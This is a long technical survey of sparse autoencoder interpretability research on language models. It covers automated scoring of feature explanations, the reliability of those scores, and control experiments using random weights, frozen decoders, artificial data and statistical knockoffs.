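| Model | Variance along PC1 | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 33% | 32% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 14% | 12% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90% | 90% | 75% | 95% |

Adding an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2 raised the share from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, and changed L0 and the error outside PC1 by less than 1 per cent. Penalising activation strength therefore has a benefit as well as a drawback. However, the penalty did not make the SAE represent PC1 with one feature. The number of features partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to 1,307, and these features still made up 73 per cent of the top 50. They were more reproducible, but this does not show that they were more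 meaningful.

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the average vector, remove the component along PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add both back to its output before passing it to the model. In the affected models, 73 to 99.5 per cent of the top 50 features then recurred. The error outside PC1 fell by 33.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8 to 4.9 per cent in the other models. The likely reason is that, on tokens with massive activations, an ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features to represent PC1.

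Leaving features aligned with PC1 out of an existing SAE's importance ranking makes the top 50 features about as reproducible as retraining does. This excludes at most 4 per cent of the active features.

Not every SAE needs the correction. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7 per cent. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 largely avoid the problem because they rescale every vector to the same length. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share of the variance is typically about twice as large outside PC1 as it is overall. Measuring PC1's share before training takes little compute and shows whether the problem is likely to arise.

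Classifiers built on 20 features were about as accurate with the bypass as without it, and 32 to 56 per cent of all features still did not recur in another run when the bypass was used.

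## Automated explanation and scoring of features, from 2023

The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million live features. A person who spent five minutes describing each one would need a million hours, or about 500 working years, so researchers use language models to write and test the descriptions.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for automatically explaining neurons and scoring the explanations. An explainer model is given text excerpts marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of the neuron. A simulator model is then given only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation scores higher the closer these predictions are to the real activations. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 for both roles and applied the method to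 GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

### Simulating neurons

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 excerpts and gave the explainer the 20 that activated the neuron most. The score is the correlation between the simulator's predicted activations and the true ones. Correlation ignores scale, so a simulator that predicts 0, 0 and 9 when the true values are 0, 0 and 3 scores a perfect 1.

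The team also tried a causal score. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL ran, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They compared this with the effect of replacing the activations with their average. The causal score took too much compute for routine use, but correlation was a reasonable substitute.

Most neurons scored badly, with just over 1,000 of the 307,200 having explanations that scored at least 0.8, according to OpenAI's summary of the paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Bills and colleagues then looked for directions that were easier to explain. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's predictions, and repeated the process. In one layer this gave an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. GPT-4 could therefore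 explain and simulate some directions well, so its own limits were not the only reason for the neurons' low scores. Because the procedure optimises the score itself, though, the result does not show that the model uses these directions.

A bad explanation can also score well. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each neuron was active on all the text its explanation covered and on nothing else, and whether changing the neuron had the expected effect. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or none of the expected effect.

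### The first protocol for SAE features

Bricken and colleagues adapted the method to SAE features, with Claude 2 as both explainer and simulator. Bills and colleagues had scored explanations on a mixture of top examples and random text. An SAE feature is inactive on almost all random text, so such a test only shows whether the simulator can tell strong activations from zero. Bricken and colleagues chose a wider range of nine-token excerpts:

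| Source of excerpts | For the explainer | For scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activation interval | 10 | 6 |
| Twelve other intervals, two from each | 24 | 24 |
| Random text | 5 | 10 |
| The feature's top tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 49 | 60 |

The excerpts in the fourth row guard against explanations that are too broad. For a feature that responds to "the" in texts on machine learning, they contain "the" in other kinds of text. Without them, the explanation "the word 'the'" would score nearly as well as the correct one.

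The team scaled all activations to whole numbers from 0 to 9. They also gave the explainer the interval each excerpt came from and the output tokens the feature promoted or suppressed most. In a new conversation, Claude received the explanation and the 60 held-out excerpts in random order, without the feature's true activations, and predicted an activation for each of the 540 tokens. The team put all 60 excerpts in one prompt to save computation, although ideally they would have used a separate prompt for each.

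The score is Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and true activations, which compares the order of the values and ignores their size. If the true activations are 1, 2 and 9 and the predictions are 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation is 1, while the ordinary correlation is 0.92. When Claude predicted the same value everywhere, usually zero, the correlation was undefined and the team recorded a score of 0. Features scored much better than neurons, which agrees with the blinded human ratings.

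In a separate test on output tokens, Claude received the same explanation and 100 tokens, 50 of them random and 50 from those the feature promotes most. The team left out the top ten promoted tokens because the explainer had seen them. Claude had to decide whether each token could plausibly follow text that activates the feature. Its average accuracy was 74 per cent for features and 58 per cent for neurons, against 50 per cent for guessing. Like the list of promoted tokens on a feature page, this result is evidence about the model as well as the text. The activation score is weaker evidence about the model, since it can be high even when the model's weights are randomised.

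### Cheaper scoring tasks

Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to predict a value for every token. Bricken and colleagues estimated that simulating 100,000 features on one text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues proposed simpler tasks in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025, first released in October 2024). They argued that an explanation should work as a classifier that separates text where the feature is active from text where it is not. Since a feature is zero on nearly every token, most of the variation in its activations comes from whether it is active at all.

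In detection, the scorer receives an explanation and several excerpts, and predicts which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the explanation and the excerpts into vectors, and checks whether the active excerpts lie closer to the explanation than the inactive ones. Surprisal scoring checks whether the explanation makes active excerpts easier for a language model to predict than inactive ones.

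| Task | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | not reported | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The costs are for scoring each feature on 100 excerpts, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for every method except embedding. The higher figure for simulation is for predicting one token at a time. The lower one requires the scorer's probabilities for its prompt tokens, which providers of the best closed models do not offer. At these prices, scoring the 12 million live features of the largest Sonnet SAE would cost about $71,000 with detection and about $2.2 million with token-by-token simulation.

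Fuzzing agrees best with the human ratings, but those ratings cover only 81 explanations. The raters judged how well an explanation fitted the active tokens in a passage. This is close to the fuzzing task, so some of the agreement may come from the similarity.

When an explanation's scores disagree, the difference helps to locate the fault. The explanation "verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. It clearly fits when the word "is" is marked, but is nearly useless on unmarked text because so many sentences contain such a verb. Another explanation, which described web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because it did not specify which part of the address activates the feature.

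All these tasks test what a feature responds to. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. For such features they proposed intervention scoring, in which the model generates text with and without a change to the feature. The score is how much more probable a scorer rates the explanation given the changed text than given the unchanged text. Comparisons have to use interventions of equal strength, because a very strong one can make the model repeat a single word, which is trivial to explain. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than others, so a low fuzzing score does not always mean that a feature is uninterpretable.

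### Sort and contrastive tests

In August 2024 Anthropic described two ways to test a feature without a written explanation of it. The judge, Claude 3 Haiku, received the feature's top activating examples directly, so a badly worded explanation could not lower the score.

The contrastive test starts from about a hundred concepts, such as photosynthesis and sham elections. For each concept, Claude writes one sentence that involves it and another that doesn't but is otherwise as similar as possible. The judge then looks at a feature that is active on only one of the sentences and guesses which one. This can expose features that are less precise than they look. If a feature's top examples suggest flowers, but it is active on a sentence about one flower and not on a similar sentence about another, the judge can do no better than chance. The test cannot detect concepts that a feature misses in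 both sentences, because it only uses features that are active on one.

In the sort test, the judge sees the top examples of two features and decides which feature a new example activates. If a feature responds to several unrelated things, its top examples may not help the judge place the new example. When the two features are closely related, the test also shows whether a reader could tell them apart. Random pairs are easier, since a judge can separate a feature for Arabic script from one for cake recipes without understanding either precisely.

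Anthropic had no independent measure of feature quality to check these tests against. It kept those whose results improved as the SAE's training loss fell, because the team had concluded from earlier experiments that a lower loss means better features. This filters out noisy tests, but it could also discard a test that correctly showed features getting worse while the loss improved.

### The measure in SAEBench

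*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of eight evaluations that has become the usual way to compare SAEs. Its automated interpretability measure is a form of detection, with GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and judge. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the sampling. For each feature, the explainer reads 15 windows of 21 tokens. Ten contain the feature's strongest activations, and five are sampled at random with a preference for stronger activations. The judge then classifies 14 new windows: two with the strongest activations, two sampled with the same preference, and ten from random text. The score is the share of windows the judge classifies correctly, averaged over a sample of features.

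A judge that called every window inactive would usually get ten of the 14 right, or 71 per cent. One that recognised only the two strongest windows would get 86 per cent. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the measure five times on a Gemma Scope SAE and found an average of 83.9 per cent, which is less than halfway from the 71 per cent baseline to a perfect score.

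Chanin also found that a difference of less than 1.6 percentage points between two single runs can easily be noise. The measure could not reliably distinguish four variants of a Matryoshka SAE. But Karvonen and colleagues found that scores rose consistently with the number of features in every SAE design, and Paulo and colleagues saw the same trend with their own scores.

A different formula removes the reward for always answering "inactive". *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses four active and four inactive excerpts for each feature. If $r^+$ is the share of active excerpts that the explanation matches and $r^-$ the share of inactive ones that it rejects, the score is their harmonic mean:

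$$I = \frac{2\, r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}.$$

If the explanation matches no excerpts, the score is zero. If it matches half of the active excerpts and none of the inactive ones, the score is 0.67. The same result would score 0.86 in SAEBench.

### How the choice of examples decides the score

The choice of examples affects both the explanation and its score. Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer either a feature's top examples or examples from its whole range of activations. Top examples produced narrower explanations, with which the scorer was better at rejecting inactive text but missed more of the weakly active text. For one feature, the explanation from top examples described buffers as things that separate or protect. The explanation from the whole range also covered "buff" and "Buffy", which raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the top examples clearly concerned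 food, and the explanation based on them scored 0.89. Given examples from the whole range, the explainer wrote a vague sentence about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

On average, explanations scored better when they were based on examples from the whole range of activations. But this result depends on testing across the whole range too, because a test that used only the strongest activations would not lower an explanation's score for missing weak ones.

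The mix of active and inactive examples has an even larger effect. Goodfire's test of its neuron descriptions already had this weakness, and it is worse for SAE features because they are active on so few tokens. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000, and an explanation correctly flags 95 per cent of active tokens but wrongly flags 1 per cent of inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive tokens, is (95 + 99)/2, or 97 per cent. But in a million tokens of ordinary text, the explanation flags 95 of the 100 active tokens and 9,999 inactive ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of the flagged tokens are active.

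Balanced accuracy hardly changes if the explanation gets worse in this respect. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) works out what happens when someone broadens an explanation at random, so that it flags a further fraction $q$ of the text it used to reject. Rearranged, the result is

$$\Delta = \frac{q}{2}\,(\text{share of active tokens missed} - \text{share of inactive tokens rejected}).$$

With $q$ = 0.01, the score of the explanation in the example changes by 0.01/2 × (0.05 − 0.99), a drop of about half a percentage point. But the number of false alarms doubles, and the share of flagged tokens that are active falls from 0.94 to 0.48 per cent.

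A much larger sample of random text would help. An explanation with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of flagging none of 100 random inactive tokens. For half of the flagged tokens to be active, the rate would have to be about one in 10,500, and 100 examples are too few to measure a rate that low.

Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for their artificial mix of examples by importance weighting. Each token from a random excerpt has a weight of 1. Each token from an activation interval has a weight equal to the feature's density multiplied by the share of its activations that fall in that interval. This restores the proportions of ordinary text, but it makes nearly the whole score depend on text where the feature is inactive. For a feature with a density of one in 10,000, the 90 tokens in the ten random excerpts have a total weight of 90, while the 450 tokens in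 the other 50 excerpts have a total weight of at most 0.045.

An explanation can therefore score well if it leads the simulator to predict zero almost everywhere, even if it barely describes what activates the feature. An explanation that identifies every activation but produces a few false positives scores poorly. After weighting, many features scored close to zero, while neurons' scores fell less because neurons are active on much more of the random text. Bricken and colleagues reported the unweighted scores as their main result.

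No single weighting solves this, because identifying text that activates a feature and avoiding false alarms are different abilities. Reporting them separately, with the first broken down by activation strength, is more informative.

Harder inactive examples make false alarms easier to find, because a random excerpt rarely contains the words that a broad explanation would confuse with the right ones. For their study of massive activations, Delisle and Tan added as many as 50 inactive excerpts per feature in which a feature with a similar decoder direction was active. They also had two language models, one from Alibaba and one from Mistral, test each other's explanations, so that neither judged its own wording. The scorer rated its confidence for each excerpt, and the score was the chance that a random active excerpt ranked above a random inactive one. This score needs no cutoff, but it does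 not measure how many flagged excerpts in ordinary text would be active.

### How far the scores can be trusted

In 2026 two studies examined the scoring process. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 features at a time from SAEs for two models, varying the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. Together these choices affected the scores more than the SAE's design did, in both models and on all four tests. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in scores, and the SAE's design for less than 7 per cent.

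Average scores varied less than the scores of individual features. On Pythia-160M, average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But the ten features with the best detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict, so a researcher who selects the "most interpretable" features from a single run is selecting them mostly by chance.

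Detection was the most stable test. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, including a simple rewording of the explanation. Paulo and colleagues had found that fuzzing agreed well with human judgements, but they compared scores within one fixed procedure. Fuzzing may work well in that setting and still be a poor basis for comparing results from different papers.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a more specific fault in the fuzzing data on Neuronpedia. The code that builds the tests marks the same number of tokens on every inactive excerpt in a run, 3.6 on average, while active excerpts average 1.9 marked tokens. A rule that is given this number and labels every excerpt with that many marks "inactive" achieved a balanced accuracy of 96.9 per cent on 500 GPT-2 features, compared with 83.8 per cent for the language models that had read the explanations.

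The language models did not necessarily use the shortcut. Chen rebuilt the excerpts so that active and inactive ones had the same pattern of marks, and the counting rule then did no better than chance. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.1 percentage points. The scores may therefore be sound, but high scores on the original data could not show this on their own.

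Simulation has a similar weakness. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the true activations. A predictor given only the average activation of each excerpt would score 0.288. A simulator can therefore get much of its score by predicting which excerpts are active, without predicting which tokens are. Chen recommends also reporting the correlation within excerpts.

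Shuffling the explanations between features is a simple way to check whether a model uses them. Chen did this with Jev, a commercial model released in 2026 that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. On windows cut at random positions from web text, its average correlation was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both models were clearly using the explanations, though their scores were modest.

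### Descriptions without a dictionary

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that applies the explain-and-predict idea to whole activation vectors. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the language model under study. One turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, and the text takes the place of an SAE's feature activations. In their experiments the reconstructions explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

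Because there is no fixed set of features, nobody has to label millions of them, and a description can combine ideas that a list of labels would keep separate. But the reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training the models on summaries of text and then penalising large departures from that starting point. The descriptions still contain false details. They might, for example, name a king who is never mentioned in a passage about a historical dynasty. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur on neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

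The researchers also tested a description by intervening on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation vector mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. When they added it at high enough strength, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, though this worked only about half the time.

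## Control experiments with random baselines and known answers, 2023 to 2026

A high score is evidence of meaningful features only if meaningless features would score lower. Some researchers test this by randomising the language model, or part of the SAE, and rerunning the usual checks. Others train SAEs on artificial data whose underlying features they know. Several of the usual checks have done badly in these tests.

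### Shuffled weights in 2023

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a control version of their one-layer transformer, in which they had shuffled the entries of each weight matrix. Shuffling keeps the distribution of the weights but destroys the structure learned in training. The features of this SAE had a higher median automated interpretability score than those of the SAE trained on the original model.

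Many of the shuffled model's features respond to a single token, such as "span", "file" or the full stop. The team called a feature single-token if the same token had the highest activation in all 20 examples from its strongest interval. The shuffled model has more of these features than the real model, and its single-token features respond only to that token even at their weakest activations, which makes them easy to explain and predict. Among the remaining features, the real model's scored higher than the shuffled model's, which did about as badly as neurons. Some of the shuffled model's remaining features were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or computer code, and the team could not find sensible interpretations for them.

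A transformer with random weights still preserves the identity of a token. Every occurrence of "span" enters the transformer as the same vector, and a fixed random matrix turns it into another fixed vector. An SAE can find that second vector even though the model has learned nothing about the word.

In human scoring, the shuffled model's features formed one group at 0 and another at higher scores. Even the higher group scored below the real features, because the rubric also gives points when the tokens a feature promotes make sense. Without those points, a feature can still score up to 11 out of 14, which is above 8, the team's threshold for "quite interpretable". A perfect single-token feature could therefore pass in a model that has learned nothing.

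The two models differed more clearly in how their features affected the output. When Claude judged which tokens a feature promotes, its median accuracy was 74 per cent for the real model and 50 per cent, the same as guessing, for the shuffled one.

### Random transformers with up to 6.9 billion parameters

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the control on much larger models. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three random versions. The first had the weights from before training. The second had each weight matrix replaced with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. The third was like the second but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's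 input. As a negative control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token.

They then scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether marked tokens fit an explanation. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the negative control scored close to chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest model. Explained variance was also often similar between trained and random versions. Loss recovered is uninformative here because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

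A little algebra shows why random layers can leave so much for an SAE to find. Suppose that an activation vector is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions and $z$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions change, but the sparse list $z$ stays the same. In toy experiments, a random MLP made some data easier to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues could not tell whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure from their input or add to it.

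They did find a measure that separates trained from random models. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of how its activation is distributed over the different tokens in its top examples. The entropy is zero for a feature that is active on only one token, and 3 bits for one whose activation is spread equally over eight. Entropy rises from layer to layer in trained models but stays low in random ones. High entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract, because the negative control also had high entropy in every layer.

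The paper was originally called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title fits the evidence better because it places the fault in the metrics. The researchers say they are not claiming that SAEs miss what trained models learn. According to a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring pipeline.

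Tests with known answers can give a different result. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. A model given a list of moves has to compute where the pieces are, so a feature for a knight on a particular square cannot simply copy a token.

### Data with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) combined a test on artificial data with random baselines on real models. For the artificial data, they built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. They trained four sparse autoencoder designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka.

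When feature frequencies were realistic, with some features much more common than others, three of the designs explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. TopK recovered 43 per cent under these conditions and 99.9 per cent when all features were equally common.

Explained variance can be high even when recovery is low, because common features account for most of the variance. If a feature's frequency were inversely proportional to its rank, the most common 9 per cent of 3,200 features would supply about 70 per cent of all activations. An SAE that learned only those features would reconstruct the data fairly well but miss nearly all the rare ones.

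The artificial data is also very crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so if 20 features are active at strength 1, a detector for an absent feature picks up interference of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{20}$, or 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.14 for the Conjecture team's 2022 data, which had about five active features in 256 dimensions, and their SAEs recovered nearly everything. Crowding is not the whole explanation, since TopK succeeded in the same 100-dimensional space when frequencies were equal. A more realistic test could be easier or harder, because nobody knows how many underlying features a real model has active at once. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it could only be harder, but with 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, as in their main experiments on a real model, the interference would be about 0.26.

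They also tried SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features. The table shows their results with 100 active features. Recovery is the mean max cosine similarity that the Conjecture team used, which is 1 for a perfect match.

| Design | Explained variance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 94.7% | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 89.1% | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 88.9% | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 84.0% | 0.375 |

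TopK did better than the other designs on artificial data, but on real activations from a language model it was no better than they were at beating random baselines.

An SAE can learn something about the true directions even when its recovery is low. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used trained SAE decoders as the starting point for a slower method that alternates between finding the activations and improving the directions. On a recovery score with a maximum of 1, measured on inputs unlike the training data, starting from a TopK decoder gave 0.87 immediately and 0.94 after five rounds. A random start gave 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to catch up. The advantage was smaller for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. This problem was also artificial, and fairly small.

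Researchers can use known answers to test metrics as well as SAEs. In his audit of SAEBench, Chanin checked whether its scores can distinguish different stages of training and track the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial data. Two metrics, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed more than one of his tests, and he recommends against using them to evaluate SAEs. Both remove a few features linked to a concept and measure how a classifier's output changes.

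### Freezing part of the SAE

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. They used three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, while the encoder trains normally.
- The soft-frozen decoder can move, but each column must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random detectors, while the decoder learns to reconstruct from whatever they pick up.

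The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 500 million tokens. The team compared them on reconstruction and three other tests.

The interpretability score measures how accurately GPT-4o-mini, given a feature's description, separates 50 passages that activate the feature from 50 random ones. Sparse probing selects the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then trains a simple classifier on it. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both tests. Causal editing tries to change one fact without changing others. For example, researchers replace some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages the success rates for changing the intended fact and preserving the rest.

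The paper's summary reports near ties on all three: 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs in interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 in sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 in causal editing. But these scores do not all come from the same baseline, as the results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160 show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
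| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder nearly ties with the trained SAE in probing but does much worse at editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE at editing and nearly matches it in interpretability, but scores 0.06 lower in probing. The frozen decoder also depends partly on the data, because the team drew its directions to match the covariance of real activations. With uniformly random directions, its explained variance falls to 0.430.

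### How much the near ties prove

If a baseline that cannot have learned good features scores as well as a trained SAE, a high score on that test is not evidence that the SAE has learned them. The trained features may still be meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues largely accept this, and call their results a critique of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". But they also conclude that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's mechanisms, which needs more evidence than baselines matching trained SAEs on these tests.

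Interpretability scores and sparse probing depend only on when features are active, which the encoder determines. In both decoder baselines, the encoder trains on real activations, so it can learn to detect real properties of the text. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairer control for these tests, and its features scored much lower on interpretability than the trained SAE's. Only about 30 per cent of them scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

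Sparse probing is still a weak test, because even the frozen encoder scored 0.638. With tens of thousands of random detectors, a few will correlate with almost any concept, and probing selects the best one. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reached a similar result without training an SAE, using directions from the unembedding matrix, which the language model uses to score output tokens. These directions achieved 92 to 100 per cent of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy. They are not random, since the language model learned them, but they show that good probing results do not require an SAE.

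Causal editing is more informative at layer 12 than elsewhere. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 for changing the fact and 1 for preserving other facts, which averages to 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, all the SAEs, even the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama had failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Near ties at these layers mean little because no SAE scored much better than an edit that changes nothing.

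The columns of a soft-frozen decoder can still move far from their random starting directions. A column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction has $0.8^2$, or 64 per cent, of its squared length along that direction and 36 per cent perpendicular to it. If a concept's direction is perpendicular to the starting direction, the column can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

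Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any column could match a given direction exactly is below $10^{-315}$. They infer that the SAE's performance must come from combining nearly fixed random directions. But a column can learn a good deal about a concept without matching it exactly.

They also tried stricter limits, and those results show how much the movement contributes. All the SAEs in the next table started from uniformly random directions.

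| Minimum similarity to start | Squared length free to change | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Letting training change just 10 per cent of each decoder direction's squared length closes three quarters of the gap in causal editing between the frozen decoder and the fully trained one. This is evidence that learned directions matter, although it also shows that they need not be accurate. Probing shows no such pattern, as expected, because it uses only the encoder's output.

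The team trained three SAEs of each kind and tested whether the fully trained ones performed significantly better. They did in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in editing. The 19 non-significant results do not establish equality, because a test with only three runs on each side can easily miss a real gap. The trained SAE's lead in probing also grew from 0.03 to 0.05 when the classifier could use five features instead of one.

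### Replies and further tests

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) comes closest to a reply with new data. Korznikov and colleagues had suggested that SAEs train "lazily", improving their reconstructions while their directions hardly move. As evidence, they showed that after a tenth of training, when explained variance was already close to its final value, many decoder columns still had similarities near 0.8 to their starting directions. Noël measured similarity at the end of training and found a median of 0.231 when the decoder was free to move. With the soft-frozen constraint, the median was 0.800, exactly at the constraint's limit, which suggests that training would have moved the columns further without it.

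Noël also ablated features one at a time and found that trained features had 1.19 times the effect of soft-frozen ones. The size of this modest difference depends on how tightly the constraint restricts the baseline.

A test on a known mechanism separates trained SAEs from random baselines more clearly. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 should continue with "Mary", and researchers have traced many of the components involved. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites an experiment that tried to control this behaviour by editing a few features, in which an SAE with a frozen decoder did much worse than trained ones. So at least one causal test can detect what the decoder learns, though it covers only one task in a small model.

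### Limiting false discoveries

Random baselines test an SAE as a whole. Selecting individual features raises another problem, because some will seem related to any concept by chance. If a researcher tests 32,000 unrelated features at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 1,600 will pass.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs, a method from statistics. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature's activations. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the original features do, but the procedure that creates them never uses the labels. Swapping any feature with its knockoff should leave the joint distribution of all the activations unchanged.

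The method then works as follows:

1. Train one classifier on all the features and all their knockoffs.
2. For each feature $j$, compute $W_j = \lvert \beta_j \rvert - \lvert \tilde{\beta}_j \rvert$, where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the feature and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ its weight on the knockoff.
3. Choose the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \geq t\}} \leq q.$$

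4. Select every feature with $W_j \geq t$.

An irrelevant feature is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of features that score at least $t$ below their knockoffs therefore estimates how many irrelevant features score at least $t$ above theirs. The target $q$ limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features.

Enkhbayar applied this method to an SAE with 32,768 features on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. He kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation, because the method needs more sentences than features. With $q$ = 0.1, it selected 129 of these. The formula allows at most 11 features to have scored lower than their knockoffs by the threshold or more, since 12/129 is below 0.1 and 13/129 is above it.

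The guarantee depends on the knockoffs having the right distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian, but SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the real error rate could be above 10 per cent. Even with perfect knockoffs, the limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 10 per cent of a single set of 129 could be false discoveries.

The paper also concludes that the other 75 per cent of the features carry no signal about sentiment. The method cannot show this, because it can miss features that are weak or that share their information with others. "Real" here means only that a feature helps to predict the label. A feature for French poetry could accurately describe part of the model and still fail the test. A random detector from a frozen encoder could also pass if it happened to track sentiment, so knockoffs do not replace random baselines.

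### Controls for a new study

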